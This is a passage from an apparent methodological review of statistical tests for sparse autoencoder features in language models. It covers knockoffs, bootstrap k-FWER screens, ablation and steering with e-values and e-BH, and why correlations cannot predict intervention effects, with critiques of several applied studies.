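The method gives every feature a fake copy, called a knockoff, and the copies must meet two conditions. First, swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all features and copies unchanged. Second, the copies must carry no information about the outcome beyond what the real features carry. The second condition holds automatically if the analyst makes the copies without looking at the outcome.

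Shuffling the parks feature across speeches would make a poor copy, because it would break the feature's link with the western features as well as with party. The real feature would then look better than its copy because of geography alone. A proper knockoff is still more active in western speeches, so geography gives the real feature no advantage over it.

If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, there is a formula for the copies. For one input, with its features written as a row $x$ and centred on zero, the copy is

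$$\tilde{x} = x\,(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + u\,C, \qquad C^{\top}C = 2S - S\,\Sigma^{-1}S$$

Here $u$ is a row of fresh random normal numbers and $S$ is a diagonal matrix that the analyst chooses. Each copy mixes the real features with noise. It has the same correlation as its original with every other feature, but its covariance with the original is lower than the original's variance by the matching entry of $S$. Larger entries make the copies easier to tell from the originals, which increases power, but $2\Sigma - S$ must have no negative eigenvalues.

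Near-duplicate features make this constraint tight. Take two features with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. If both get the same entry, it can be at most 0.8, and at that limit each copy has a correlation of 0.2 with its original. If the two features have a correlation of 0.99, the limit is 0.02, and the correlation between each copy and its original rises to 0.98. The test would then have almost no power to detect that the original is better. If the analyst uses one value for the whole dictionary, a single pair of near-duplicates causes this loss of power for every feature.

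Next, the analyst fits one model to all the real features and all the copies together. A common choice is a regression with a sparsity penalty, with the size of each coefficient as the measure of importance. The score for feature $j$ is the importance of the real feature minus that of its copy:

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|$$

For a feature that satisfies the null hypothesis, nothing distinguishes the original from the copy, so $W_j$ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with a score of $-t$ or lower is therefore an estimate of the number of null features with a score of $t$ or higher. Write $N_-(t)$ for the first number and $N_+(t)$ for the count of all features, null or not, with a score of $t$ or higher. The knockoff+ rule uses the smallest cutoff $t$ at which the estimated false share is no more than the chosen level $q$:

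$$\frac{1 + N_-(t)}{N_+(t)} \le q$$

This is almost the formula that proteomics researchers use with reversed peptides. With invented numbers for 1,000 features, it works like this:

| Cutoff $t$ | Features at $t$ or above | Features at $-t$ or below | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 210 | 62 | 30% |
| 0.10 | 140 | 22 | 16% |
| 0.15 | 110 | 9 | 9% |
| 0.20 | 85 | 3 | 5% |

At a level of 0.10, the rule would select the 110 features with scores of at least 0.15, or slightly more features if a cutoff between 0.10 and 0.15 also qualifies. Because of the 1 added to the numerator, knockoff+ at this level selects either nothing or at least ten features. Even if no copy wins, 1 divided by the number of selected features must be at most 0.10.

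The FDR guarantee holds exactly for any sample size, any relationship between features and outcome, and any dependence among the features. In exchange, the analyst must know the joint distribution of the features, and the inputs must be independent draws from it. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge, because conventional methods assume a model for the outcome and very little about the features. They point out that the trade makes sense when data without outcomes are plentiful. Language-model features seem a good fit, since anyone can run a model on millions of unlabelled film reviews. Candès and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary experimental evidence that the procedure still works when the distribution has to be estimated.

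### Features for film-review sentiment

Enkhbayar applied knockoffs to one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, using an SAE with 32,768 features and 4,096 labelled sentences from film reviews. Reliable estimates of the correlations between features require more sentences than features, so Enkhbayar kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation, or 1.6% of the dictionary. This selection did not use the labels, so it added no hidden tests. Enkhbayar generated the copies with the normal formula above, then fitted a penalised logistic regression on the 512 features and their 512 copies. At a level of 0.10, the cutoff was 0.158 and 129 features passed.

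The best evidence that many of these features track sentiment comes from the formula for the cutoff. For 129 features to pass at 0.10, at most 11 can have scored -0.158 or lower. If none of the 512 features carried information about sentiment and the copies were valid, about as many features should have scored -0.158 or lower as passed.

Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious correlations. This does not follow, because an informative feature can miss the cutoff when the test lacks power, and the paper's figures suggest that some did. Of the 512 scores, 332 were positive and 180 were not. Null features should split about evenly, so the surplus of 152 positive scores suggests at least about 150 informative features. If 10% of the 129 selected features are false discoveries, the selection includes only about 116 informative ones. The surplus is uncertain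 by a few dozen, but it is more likely to undercount informative features than to overcount them, because it includes only those that beat their copies more often than chance.

The choice of null hypothesis is a bigger problem for the 75% figure. SAE dictionaries contain many overlapping features, and if two features respond to nearly the same praise, neither adds much information about sentiment once the other is known. If the two are identical, both satisfy the null hypothesis even if they predict sentiment perfectly. An unselected feature may therefore be strongly linked to sentiment but overlap with other features. The test also accounts only for the other 511 features, so a feature may be selected because it correlates with one of the 32,256 that Enkhbayar left out.

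The FDR guarantee is also in doubt, because SAE activations are far from normally distributed. They are never negative, and most of them are exactly zero on most inputs. The third-ranked feature on Enkhbayar's list was active in only 5.2% of the sentences. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would be below zero at least 40% of the time. The formula mixes in some of the original, which brings the copy closer, but the copy still wouldn't be exactly zero in 95% of sentences. The real column would therefore be easy to tell from the copy, which violates the swapping condition.

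The practical damage may be small, because a logistic regression responds mostly to averages and correlations, and the copies match those. A researcher could test this by keeping the real activations and inventing a few hundred outcomes that each depend on 30 known features. Running the whole procedure on each outcome would show how much of a typical list is false. Enkhbayar reports no such test. He writes in one passage that the guarantee holds regardless of the underlying distribution, but correctly says in the abstract that it depends on a normal approximation.

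The paper also suggests that researchers can report that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but the 10% limit applies to the long-run average across many lists, not to any single list. The copies also contain random noise, so a second set of copies for the same sentences would give a somewhat different list, and Enkhbayar used only one random seed.

Sorting any set of numbers and splitting it at a cutoff produces a gap, so the paper's comparisons of selected and unselected features are less impressive than they look. The selected features have an average score 5.4 times the average size of the unselected ones, and the standardised difference between the two groups (Cohen's d) is 1.79. If the scores were pure normal noise and the top quarter counted as selected, the ratio would be about 2 and Cohen's d about 2.7, higher than the reported 1.79.

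The third number is the classifier's accuracy of 77.4%, which Enkhbayar measured on the same sentences used to train it. The paper describes the classifier in one place as using only the selected features and in another as using all 512 features and their copies, or 1,024 columns in total. An unpenalised linear classifier trained on 1,024 columns of random numbers for 4,096 randomly labelled sentences would get about 72% of those labels right. The penalty would lower this figure, but accuracy on new sentences would have been much more informative.

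The method depends on null features scoring below their copies about half the time, so some negative scores are inevitable. Enkhbayar interprets the features with the most negative scores as actively misleading, because their copies outperformed them, but chance is a simpler explanation.

The 129 features are still a reasonable list of leads, but nobody has yet described what they respond to. Seven of the top ten were active in more than half of all sentences, so those seven are unlikely to correspond to anything as specific as praise for an actor. Restricting the analysis to the most active features probably caused this, and may have removed rare features that would have been easier to interpret. With unlabelled reviews, a researcher could estimate the correlations for many more features and would not need to cut the dictionary so severely.

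### Resampling the k-th largest score

Carlson's procedure needs no model of how the features are distributed. It first reduces each feature to a yes or no for each text, depending on whether the feature was active anywhere in it. Suppose that half of the people in an experiment, chosen at random, receive a treatment and everyone then writes an answer. Let $Y_{ij}$ be 1 if feature $j$ is active in person $i$'s answer and 0 otherwise. Let $X_{ij}$ be $2Y_{ij}$ for people in the treatment group and $-2Y_{ij}$ for the rest. With equal groups, the average of $X_{ij}$ over all $n$ people is the difference between the shares of the two groups whose answers contain the feature. Dividing by its standard error gives one score per feature:

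$$T_j = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar{X}_j}{\hat{\sigma}_j}$$

where $\hat{\sigma}_j$ is the standard deviation of $X_{ij}$. The null hypothesis is that the treatment makes no difference to how often the feature appears.

The cutoff comes from a bootstrap. In each repetition, the analyst draws one random normal number $\xi_i$ for each person and recomputes every score as

$$T_j^{B} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\hat{\sigma}_j}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i\,(X_{ij} - \bar{X}_j)$$

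Subtracting the average removes any real effect, so these scores vary only by chance. The analyst sorts their absolute values and records the $k$-th largest. After repeating this 10,000 times, the analyst sets the cutoff at the value that the $k$-th largest score exceeds in only 5% of the repetitions. In a large enough sample, the chance that $k$ or more null features pass this cutoff is at most about 5%.

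All of a person's features get the same multiplier, so two features that tend to appear in the same answers also rise and fall together in the resampled scores. The procedure therefore allows any pattern of dependence without the analyst having to specify it. This includes negative correlations, for which Benjamini-Hochberg has not been proven to control the false discovery rate.

Dependence between features affects the cutoff differently depending on $k$. When $k$ is 1, redundant features loosen the cutoff, because a hundred copies of a feature are no more likely to produce a false positive than one. When $k$ is 5, redundancy also has a tightening effect, because copies of a feature that passes by chance all pass together. If every feature came in a set of five identical copies, the fifth-largest score would always equal the largest, so raising $k$ from 1 to 5 would not loosen the cutoff.

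The proof requires $k$ to stay small. It relies on the resampled $k$-th largest score having nearly the same distribution as the real one would have without any effects. For $p$ features, the error of this approximation is certain to vanish only if

$$\frac{k^8 \log^5(pn)}{n} \to 0$$

Doubling $k$ multiplies this quantity by 256, so the method can't bound the FDP of a long list. For 500 features and a limit of 10%, $k$ would have to be 51.

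The condition describes what happens as samples grow, and its constants are unknown, so we can't use it to confirm that a particular sample is large enough. For the experiment below, the expression is about 1,100 even with $k$ at 1. Direct checks are therefore more useful than the theory. Carlson used data from the same experiment to run placebo tests, which apply the procedure where there is no real effect to find. These tests produced more rejections than allowed only once $k$ was above 1,700, so the theoretical condition appears to be far stricter than necessary, at least for those data.

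### Reasons for joining a campaign

In the experiment, people explained why the writer of a tweet had joined a campaign. It came from a study of how people judge others who express an unpopular view, in this case opposition to defunding the police. In one version of the tweet, the writer had joined after reading an article on the subject, which gave them "social cover" (the study's term). In the other, the writer had joined before reading it.

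The economists who ran the experiment had ranked phrases of up to three words and found that the cover group used terms like "article" and "convincing" more often. The 2025 version of Carlson's reanalysis tested 12,005 features. Two passed with $k$ at 1, and both respond to mentions of articles. Eleven passed with $k$ at 5, with scores from 3.89 to 5.02.

One of the 11 features responds to mentions of a prestigious author or institution, and it was 7.2 percentage points more common in the cover group. Its score of 4.05 implies that it appeared in roughly 12% of that group's answers and 5% of the other group's. Rare features could not pass, because a feature that appears in $m$ answers, all from one group, scores about $\sqrt{m}$ and would need about 15 answers to reach 3.9. The method also loses power on very common features. For a feature that appears in half of all answers, the standard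 error is about 1.4 times that of an ordinary comparison of two proportions.

The bootstrap made a large difference to the longer list. Only three of its features reach the cutoff of the simple k-FWER rule, $5 \times 0.05/12{,}005$, which corresponds to a score of about 4.26. That rule allows for the worst possible dependence, in which false discoveries nearly always occur in groups of five. This pattern does not appear in these answers, so the bootstrap could use a lower score cutoff. There was little to gain with $k$ at 1, where plain Bonferroni would have selected the same two features.

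Seven of the 11 descriptions mention an article. The other four are about prestigious authors, political talk about defunding, a source that links defunding to crime, and words such as "might" that express uncertainty. All four could be false without breaking the guarantee for $k = 5$. The guarantee therefore gives the least protection to the new findings, since we could have predicted without running 12,005 tests that people mention an article more often when it seems to explain the writer's decision.

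Other evidence suggests that the list is better than this worst case. A score of 3.89 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0001, so we would expect at most about 1.2 of the 12,005 features to reach it by chance, or about 11% of the list. Benjamini-Hochberg at 0.10 would have kept at least eight of the 11 features.

The 2026 version repeats the analysis with a different SAE and sets aside 15% of the answers to check the feature descriptions. Five features passed with $k$ at 1 and 15 with $k$ at 5. One of the 15 responds to academic credentials and scholarly authority, and it was nearly 10 points more common in the cover group. The finding about prestigious authors therefore doesn't depend on one SAE. But both analyses used answers from the same experiment, so a chance imbalance between the two groups could have produced the finding both times.

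The check on descriptions can pass a useless description when the feature is rare. A language model reads each held-out answer and predicts from the description whether the feature is active. Carlson calls a feature well interpreted if more than 75% of these predictions are correct. If a feature appears in 8% of answers, a description that matched nothing would lead the model to predict "no" every time and be right 92% of the time. Reporting precision and recall would reveal the failure.

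### Beliefs about inflation

Carlson's second application in 2025 used a survey in which Americans completed the sentence "High inflation is caused by...". There were no groups to compare, so the analysis examined how often each feature appeared. It dropped features that are common in general text, to avoid findings about grammar, and tested the remaining 3,915 on 503 answers. With $k$ set to 5, it reported 818 discoveries.

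The 818 discoveries mean less than they appear to, because no false discovery was possible. The null hypothesis was that a feature has zero probability of appearing in an answer. All 3,915 features had appeared at least once, so every null hypothesis was false. A feature counted as a discovery if it appeared often enough to get a high score. The widths of the published intervals imply a score cutoff of about 3.6, so the discoveries are the features that appeared in at least 13 of the 503 answers (2.6%).

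The confidence intervals are more useful, and the 2026 version says they are what matters scientifically in this application. The procedure makes them wide enough that, with 95% probability, fewer than five of the 3,915 exclude the feature's true frequency. For example, the interval for a feature for political commentary about government or the economy is 84% to 94% of answers, and the interval for one for government budgets or spending is 28% to 43%.

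A feature for uncertainty or hedging appears in 21% to 36% of answers, a result not found in the original study, which counted topics using keyword lists. In the 2026 reanalysis, which uses another SAE, a feature for first-person expressions of uncertainty or ignorance appears in more than a third. Carlson suggests that many Americans are unsure what causes inflation and don't favour a particular theory. This seems plausible, but a feature counts as present even if it is only weakly active on one word, and people also hedge when they have a definite opinion.

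The 2026 version adds experiments with real comparisons. In one, participants read an expert's explanation that inflation came from pent-up demand after the pandemic, then wrote their own explanations the next day. Another compared people who had read a newspaper article about inflation with people who had read about tourist attractions in Miami. In a third, managers and human-resources staff wrote a company email, half with access to ChatGPT. The table lists the results next to those for the campaign experiment.

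| Texts compared | Number of texts | Features tested | Discoveries, $k = 1$ | Discoveries, $k = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for joining the campaign (2025 version) | 1,033 | 12,005 | 2 | 11 |
| Reasons for joining the campaign (2026 version) | 879 | 4,697 | 5 | 15 |
| Beliefs after an expert's explanation | 758 | 5,420 | 106 | 162 |
| Beliefs after a newspaper article | 673 | 5,548 | 3 | 17 |
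| Emails with or without ChatGPT | 138 | 5,435 | 46 | 128 |

Allowing four errors helps most when the effects are weak. In the newspaper experiment, it raised the number of discoveries from three, all uninformative (one was for the word "a" or "an" before "result"), to 17. Several of the 17 concerned supply, demand and consumer spending, and match what the original economists had found by hand-coding the answers. In the experiment with the expert's explanation, where the effects were strong, 106 features already passed with $k = 1$. Plain Bonferroni found 97, so accounting for dependence added only nine.

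The list of 162 is also the most reliable, because four errors would be only 2.5% of it. But this error rate covers only whether each feature became more or less common, not whether its description or the conclusions drawn from it are correct. For example, a feature for "greed, excess desire, or entitlement" became more common after the explanation about pent-up demand. Carlson takes this as a sign that the explanation strengthened a popular belief that greed causes inflation. The feature might instead respond to people repeating the expert's point that consumers were eager to spend, which would make it another version of the main finding. Reading the answers in which it was active would probably show which interpretation is right.

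### What each guarantee lets a researcher say

After a valid knockoff analysis at 0.10, a researcher can say that the method produces lists in which, on average, at most 10% of the features add no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. With the bootstrap and $k$ at 5, the researcher can say that the method has at most about a 5% chance of selecting five or more features that the treatment doesn't affect.

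Whether the k-FWER guarantee is stricter than an FDR of 10% depends on the length of the list. The k-FWER guarantee limits errors to four in 95% of screens, while the FDR limits only the average proportion of errors across screens. Four errors are 10% of a list of 40, so the k-FWER guarantee is stricter for longer lists. It provides no protection for a list of four or fewer, because every feature on it could be an error.

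The two methods also behave very differently when no feature is linked to the outcome. In the earlier example of 50 such outcomes, if the tests are independent, Knockoff+ at 0.10 would select nothing in at least about 45 screens and ten or more features, all false, in each of the others. The bootstrap with $k$ at 5 would select nothing in only about seven screens, one to four false features in about 40, and more in two or three. A researcher who expects many of the outcomes to be unrelated to the model should therefore not treat a short list from the bootstrap as evidence of a real link.

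The null hypotheses suit different kinds of study. In a randomised experiment, chance alone decides who gets the treatment, so a difference in how often a feature appears is an effect of the treatment, and the bootstrap tests for such a difference. For an outcome like a disease or a speaker's party, the difference may come from a confounder such as region. Knockoffs can correct for this if other features capture the confounder, as in the parks example, but not if the dictionary has no feature for it.

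Redundant features cause problems for both methods. The bootstrap would select every copy of an obvious feature, as it did with the articles. It also selected three features for the phrase "I hope this email finds you well" in the ChatGPT experiment. Knockoffs might select one copy, or miss them all because each adds so little information beyond the others. Grouping near-duplicates before the screen, as described earlier, would help with both methods.

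Carlson suggests judging individual features informally by rerunning the procedure with increasing values of $k$ and noting when each feature first passes. In the 2025 analysis of the campaign experiment, the two features that passed at $k = 1$ deserve the most confidence. This ranking can help a researcher decide which features to follow up first, but the $k$ used for the reported guarantee has to be fixed in advance.

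## Testing features by intervening on the model

Knockoffs and the bootstrap use recorded activations, so they can link a feature to an outcome but can't show that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to change the feature inside the model and see whether the output changes.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes a feature. The researcher runs the model on an input, subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector at one layer, and lets the later layers continue from the edited vector. Steering adds some of the feature instead. If $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$ in the decoder, the two edits are

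$$\text{ablation: } x' = x - f_j(x)\,d_j \qquad\qquad \text{steering: } x' = x + s\,d_j$$

where the researcher chooses the strength $s$. The rest of the vector stays as it was, including the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), ablation suggests that a feature is necessary on some distribution of inputs, and steering suggests that it is sufficient in some context. Neither test is conclusive, because a model with two copies of a feature may still perform well when only one is ablated, and strong enough steering in almost any direction will change the output.

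How a feature is ablated can also affect the result. Suppose a feature's activation is always between 4 and 6, with an average of 5. Setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never normally reaches, so the output may change for that reason alone. Mean ablation instead sets the activation to 5, which removes only the variation. Erasing everything along a feature's direction causes a related problem. Directions in a dictionary overlap, so this also removes parts of other features. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) first used this method, then switched to subtracting only the feature's own contribution.

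The null hypothesis is that removing the feature leaves the model's output unchanged, on average over some set of prompts. This is false for almost any active feature, and a test with enough prompts would reject it even when the effect is tiny. Comparing the feature with others helps. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives each feature three control features with a similar mean activation, and tests them on text that wasn't used to choose the feature. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares features that respond to a single word or word piece with size-matched random controls. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, the difference was significant in all 26 layers, but this result is about groups of features and doesn't identify which ones matter.

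Rejecting the null hypothesis supports a conclusion about the model, but not by itself about the world. If a cancer model relies on which hospital took a scan, ablating its hospital feature will change its predictions but reveal nothing about cancer. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Position* that observations establish associations between a model's behaviour and its parts, while interventions support claims about how an edit affects some measure of behaviour over a set of prompts.

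### Evidence that can be checked at any time

Ablating every feature in a dictionary takes a lot of computing, because each feature needs its own runs of the model. Stopping each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough would save computing, but ordinary p-values aren't valid when used this way. If a researcher checks a test ten times as the data come in and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, the chance of a false positive is about 19%.

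E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true, so a large one is evidence against it. One can think of it as the winnings from a bet. Suppose the researcher runs each prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature removed, and records whether removal lowers the probability of the correct answer. For this example, let the null hypothesis be that a fall and a rise are equally likely. The researcher starts with one unit of money and bets half of it on a fall each time. The money is multiplied by 1.5 after a fall and by 0.5 after a rise:

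$$E_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 + 0.5\,s_i), \qquad s_i = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the probability falls} \\ -1 & \text{if it rises} \end{cases}$$

Under the null hypothesis the two multipliers average to 1, so the bet makes no money on average, no matter when the researcher stops. A running score with this property is called an e-process, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20 if the null hypothesis is true.

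If removing the feature lowers the probability on 80% of prompts, the money typically grows by about 20% per prompt and passes 1,000 after about 37 prompts. At 60%, betting half the money each time tends to lose money. Betting one fifth would work but would take about 340 prompts. The researcher can change the size of the bet along the way, as long as each bet depends only on earlier results.

### The e-BH rule

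Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, adapted the Benjamini-Hochberg rule to e-values. Their rule, e-BH, sorts the e-values of $K$ features from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest $k$ for which

$$e_{(k)} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and selects the top $k$ features. With 89 features and a level of 0.05, a single discovery needs an e-value of 89/0.05, or 1,780. Six discoveries need only about 297 each. The e-values below are invented.

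| Place $k$ | E-value | Required, $1{,}780/k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,780 |
| 2 | 700 | 890 |
| 3 | 610 | 593 |
| 4 | 480 | 445 |
| 5 | 330 | 356 |
| 6 | 300 | 297 |
| 7 | 90 | 254 |

The rule selects six features because the sixth e-value meets its requirement and no later one does. The top feature would not have qualified by itself.

The rule controls the FDR however the e-values depend on one another. This is useful for ablation because researchers usually test all the features on the same prompts. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022) gives a short proof. If the rule selects $R$ features, each of them has an e-value of at least $K/(\alpha R)$, so $1/R$ is at most $\alpha/K$ times that feature's e-value. The false discovery proportion adds up $1/R$ for every selected null feature, so

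$$\text{FDP} \le \frac{\alpha}{K} \sum_{j \text{ null}} E_j$$

Each $E_j$ in the sum has an expected value of at most 1, so with $K_0$ null features, the FDR is at most $\alpha K_0/K$. This bound holds even if the $E_j$ are dependent, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values.

Stopping early requires some care when there are many features. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) requires every e-process to be valid given all the information the researcher has, including results for other features. Suppose the researcher has tested feature A on 500 prompts and feature B on the first 100. If the results for A show that the next few prompts are easy to disrupt, using those results to decide when to stop testing B could bias the result for B. Testing all features on each prompt before moving to the next avoids this.

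These guarantees reduce statistical power. If removal lowers the probability on 32 of 40 prompts, the bet above gives an e-value of about 1,690, just short of the required 1,780. An ordinary test of the same 40 results gives a p-value of 0.00009, well below the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.00056 for 89 tests. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that e-BH often has an FDR far below its target and loses power as a result.

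### Six features in GPT-2 small

In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Hypothesis Testing Workshop, ICML 2026), Khera used paired ablations, running the model with and without each candidate feature, to build an e-process for that feature, and then applied e-BH to the results.

The first test used artificial data with known answers. At a level of 0.05, the method made no false discoveries in ten runs and recovered features in proportion to the size of their effects. The lack of false positives is reassuring, but it also fits the evidence that e-BH is stricter than it needs to be, which probably makes it miss features with small effects.

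The second test used GPT-2 small and a much-studied task called indirect object identification. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". Of 89 candidate features, six passed at a level of 0.05, and five of those six have published descriptions that fit the task. If most of the other 83 also have descriptions about names or repeated words, picking six features at random would be expected to give a similar result.

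Starting from 89 candidates greatly reduces the computation needed, mainly because the researcher tests fewer features. A common GPT-2 dictionary has 24,576 features, 276 times as many. Testing them all would also raise the e-value needed for a single discovery from 1,780 to 491,520. Because a successful bet grows exponentially, a feature that lowers the probability on 80% of prompts would reach the higher threshold after about 71 prompts instead of 40. The guarantee holds only if the shortlist comes from other data or from a rule that doesn't use the ablation results.

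Khera also ran Model-X knockoffs with normally distributed copies on the same data and found nothing. The comparison doesn't support the conclusion that ablation is the more powerful method.

Knockoffs and ablation test different null hypotheses: knockoffs test whether a feature adds information about a label beyond what the other features provide, while ablation tests whether the model's output depends on the feature. A feature that is equally active on every prompt can't help predict any label, so knockoffs should not select it, but the model may fail without it. A feature can also predict a label well without the later layers using it.

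The knockoff+ rule described earlier also can't return a short list, because of the 1 added to its numerator. At a level of 0.05, it selects either at least 20 features or none. Suppose that exactly six of the 89 candidates are informative and that they have the six largest scores. To select anything, the rule would in practice need the next 14 features to beat their copies as well. Each has an even chance, so the probability is about 1 in 16,000. An empty result is therefore almost certain, even if knockoffs rank all six informative features at the top. (A variant without the added 1 can return shorter lists, but it controls only a modified version of the FDR.)

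A level of 0.20 would lower the minimum to five, so knockoffs could find six features. Comparing the rankings would be fairer still, since it would show whether Khera's six features have high knockoff scores. If many features are informative, an empty list needs another explanation, such as near-duplicates in the dictionary or normally distributed copies that fit sparse activations poorly.

This task yields many associations. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, compared GPT-2 small's failures with its successes on 300 prompts. Of the 24,576 features in one layer, 146 differed significantly after a Holm correction, a slightly more powerful version of Bonferroni. That count isn't directly comparable with Khera's six, because the two studies tested different sets of features and asked different questions. But Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*,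 examined both association and ablation on the task, and found features that responded strongly to particular names but were only partly responsible for the model's answers.

A feature that fails an ablation test may still contribute to the output as part of a group. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a forum post, describes an experiment on copying repeated text. Removing the five features most associated with copying lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, removing the top 50 lowered it by 10.1, and removing 50 random features lowered it by less than one. The top 50 account for an average of only about 0.2 points each, which a test of single features could easily miss.

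Larger dictionaries may make this worse. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) increased a Gemma 2 2B dictionary from 16,384 to about a million features. Their measure of how much the dictionary represents grew by a factor of 15.6, but their measure of its influence on the output grew by a factor of only 4.35. Screening the larger dictionary would therefore mean testing 64 times as many features, many of which probably have little effect by themselves.

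When small effects matter, estimating an effect's size is more useful than only testing whether the effect exists. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals for intervention effects that remain valid whenever the researcher checks them. An interval near zero indicates that the effect is small, whereas a failed test could also mean that there were too few prompts.

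### Why association does not determine the effect

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that it is impossible in general to predict the effect of ablation from ordinary data.

A small example, adapted from one of theirs, shows why. Suppose a model's activation has two coordinates that happen to be equal on every prompt, so the prompts give (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 1, 2 and 3. The first coordinate is our feature, and it correlates perfectly with the output. All of the following rules fit the data:

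| Rule inside the model | Output for (2, 2) | Output after lowering the feature by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 2 | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 2 | 2 |
| 4 × second − 3 × first | 2 | 5 |

The same edit lowers the output, raises it or leaves it unchanged, depending on a rule that can't be determined from the observations. One can prove this by taking any rule that fits the data and adding a slope along a direction in which the observed activations never vary. The new rule gives the same output on every observed prompt, so every correlation, rank test and regression stays the same. But an edit that moves the activation along that direction now has a different effect, which can be made any size, positive or negative, by choosing the slope.

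The theorem applies only to edits that move activations outside the range of variation in the data. Nearly all edits in the study's own evaluation did this. The study grouped prompts by task, answer and length, with at most 11 per group, while the activations had hundreds or thousands of dimensions. More than 99.9% of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed variation. With enough varied prompts, the theorem might no longer apply, but a feature's correlation could still mislead if that feature nearly always occurs with another.

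Researchers who have the model itself can avoid the problem by computing gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a small change in each activation. Multiplying the gradient by the planned edit predicts the edit's effect, and one backward pass through the model gives the gradient for every feature on a given prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared these predictions with real ablations on 11 tasks, such as naming capitals, adding numbers and identifying indirect objects. For the comparison from ordinary data, they used a linear probe, which regresses the output on the feature's score at the final word of the prompt. For the ablations that changed the output, the table shows how often each method correctly predicted the direction of change.

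| Model | Features in dictionary | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 24,576 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 16,384 | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 131,072 | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores worse than chance partly because the study counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads only the final position, so it predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt. In 331 cases, the probe and the average gradient both predicted a non-negligible effect for a feature on a task. By my count from the published figures, they agreed on the direction in 217 of these (66%), so the probe does carry some information about direction when it predicts an effect.

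The probe is much worse at predicting the size of steering effects. For features selected by a standard importance test, the gradient typically predicted an effect only 3% to 5% as large as the probe implied. Small steering experiments on another set of features closely matched the gradient's predictions. But the gradient is reliable only for moderate edits. When the researchers pushed features by five times their maximum activation, its predictions were off by more than half for most features.

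This suggests a way to choose candidates that takes little compute. A researcher could use gradients to rank every feature in the dictionary on one set of prompts, then ablate the top features on another set and apply e-BH. Guo and colleagues tried the first step and found that groups of features chosen by gradient had larger ablation effects on held-out prompts than groups chosen by correlation, in all 28 combinations of model and task. One would hope for this result, since the gradient estimates the ablation effect. They add that ordinary discovery scores remain useful for finding candidates.

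### When a scientific screen needs an intervention

A screen doesn't need ablation if the feature serves only to measure something in the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues use features this way to find out, for example, what kinds of headlines get more clicks. They take features from a model that turns text into numbers and keep those that predict the outcome. Ablating a feature would change the model's numbers, but it wouldn't test whether headlines that express surprise get more clicks, because that depends on readers.

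The same is true when researchers intervene on the world. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (2026) uses features to look for effects of an experimental treatment on the behaviour of ants in videos. Researchers apply the treatment to the ants, so the causal evidence comes from the experiment, and the model serves as a measuring instrument. Carlson's studies of political opinion and inflation work the same way.

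Showing that a model uses a feature requires an intervention. The 129 features that Enkhbayar selected carry information about whether a film review is positive, but this doesn't show that Pythia relies on any of them. Anyone who wants to correct a model's errors by removing a feature, or change its behaviour by steering, also has to test that intervention directly.

Many scientific projects make both kinds of claim. Goodfire's claim that nine features account for most of Pleiades's performance is about the model, and ablation is a suitable test for it. Goodfire also claims that fragment length differs in people with Alzheimer's. That claim is about patients, and ablation can't test it. Goodfire tested it with a simple classifier that doesn't use Pleiades.

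Ablation can still help researchers choose which leads to follow. If a model predicts a disease better than doctors can, and 40 features correlate with the disease, the few that the model's predictions depend on are a sensible place to start looking for the reason it outperforms them. But features the model doesn't use may be just as informative about the disease, so failing an ablation test is a poor reason to discard a lead.

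*Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) uses separate names for these levels of evidence in particle physics. A feature associated with a physical concept is a "candidate". If it also passes tests on new data and against matched controls, it is a "validated" read-out, which physicists can use for measurement. A feature is "causal" only if it also passes intervention tests. In those tests, the researchers remove the feature to see whether the part of the model that makes the final prediction depends on it, and write it in to see whether the prediction moves in the expected direction.

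## From a candidate feature to a confirmed claim

A feature that passes a screen is a candidate. To turn it into a claim, researchers need a test that the screen could not have influenced. A test is confirmatory if they fixed the feature, its description, the direction of the effect, the statistical method and the threshold before seeing the data. If the data influenced any of these, the test is exploratory.

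The same calculation can either suggest a claim or confirm one. Suppose a researcher compares a feature for hedging between two groups of survey answers and gets a p-value of 0.01. The p-value has its usual meaning if she wrote down the feature and the direction beforehand, but not if she picked the feature because she noticed the hedging while reading the answers.

### Choosing and testing on the same data

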